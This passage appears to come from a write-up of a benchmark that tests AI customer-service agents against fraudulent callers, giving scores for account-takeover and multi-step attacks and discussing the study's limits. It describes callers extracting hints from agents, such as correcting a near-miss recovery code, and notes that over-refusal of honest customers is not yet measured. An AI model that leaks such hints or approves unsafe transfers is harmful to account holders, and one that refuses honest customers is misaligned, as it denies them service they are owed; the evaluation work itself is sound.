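| Taking over an account | 8 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Longer attacks in several steps | 9 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 4 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| All scenarios | 64.5% | 57.9% | 53.3% | 49.5% |

The longer attacks test whether an agent remembers what a caller has already revealed. For instance, a caller gives a recovery code that is almost right, then the correct one. The correct code would be acceptable as a first answer, but after a near miss it suggests that the caller is guessing. A conversation can leak far more than a refused payment does, because an agent that explains what was wrong with the first answer helps the caller correct it.

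These scores probably overstate the agents' performance. In the main test, the researchers gave each agent the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51%. A language model also graded the agents from the transcripts, without a separate check of what they had done to the accounts, so it could have missed an unsafe transfer if the agent then responded cautiously. Each agent attempted each scenario only once, which leaves a margin of error of about nine percentage points on each overall score, so differences between agents with similar scores could easily be due to chance.

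Pai and Xian haven't yet tested the agents with legitimate callers, so the results don't measure how well the agents serve them. An agent that wrongly refused 1% of honest customers could get the same score as one that refused 20%. The researchers plan to add honest callers whose requests closely resemble the fraudulent ones. In one existing scenario, the caller asks for a cash machine limit $10 above the maximum. In the matching test, an honest customer would ask for exactly the maximum, and the agent would have to approve the request.
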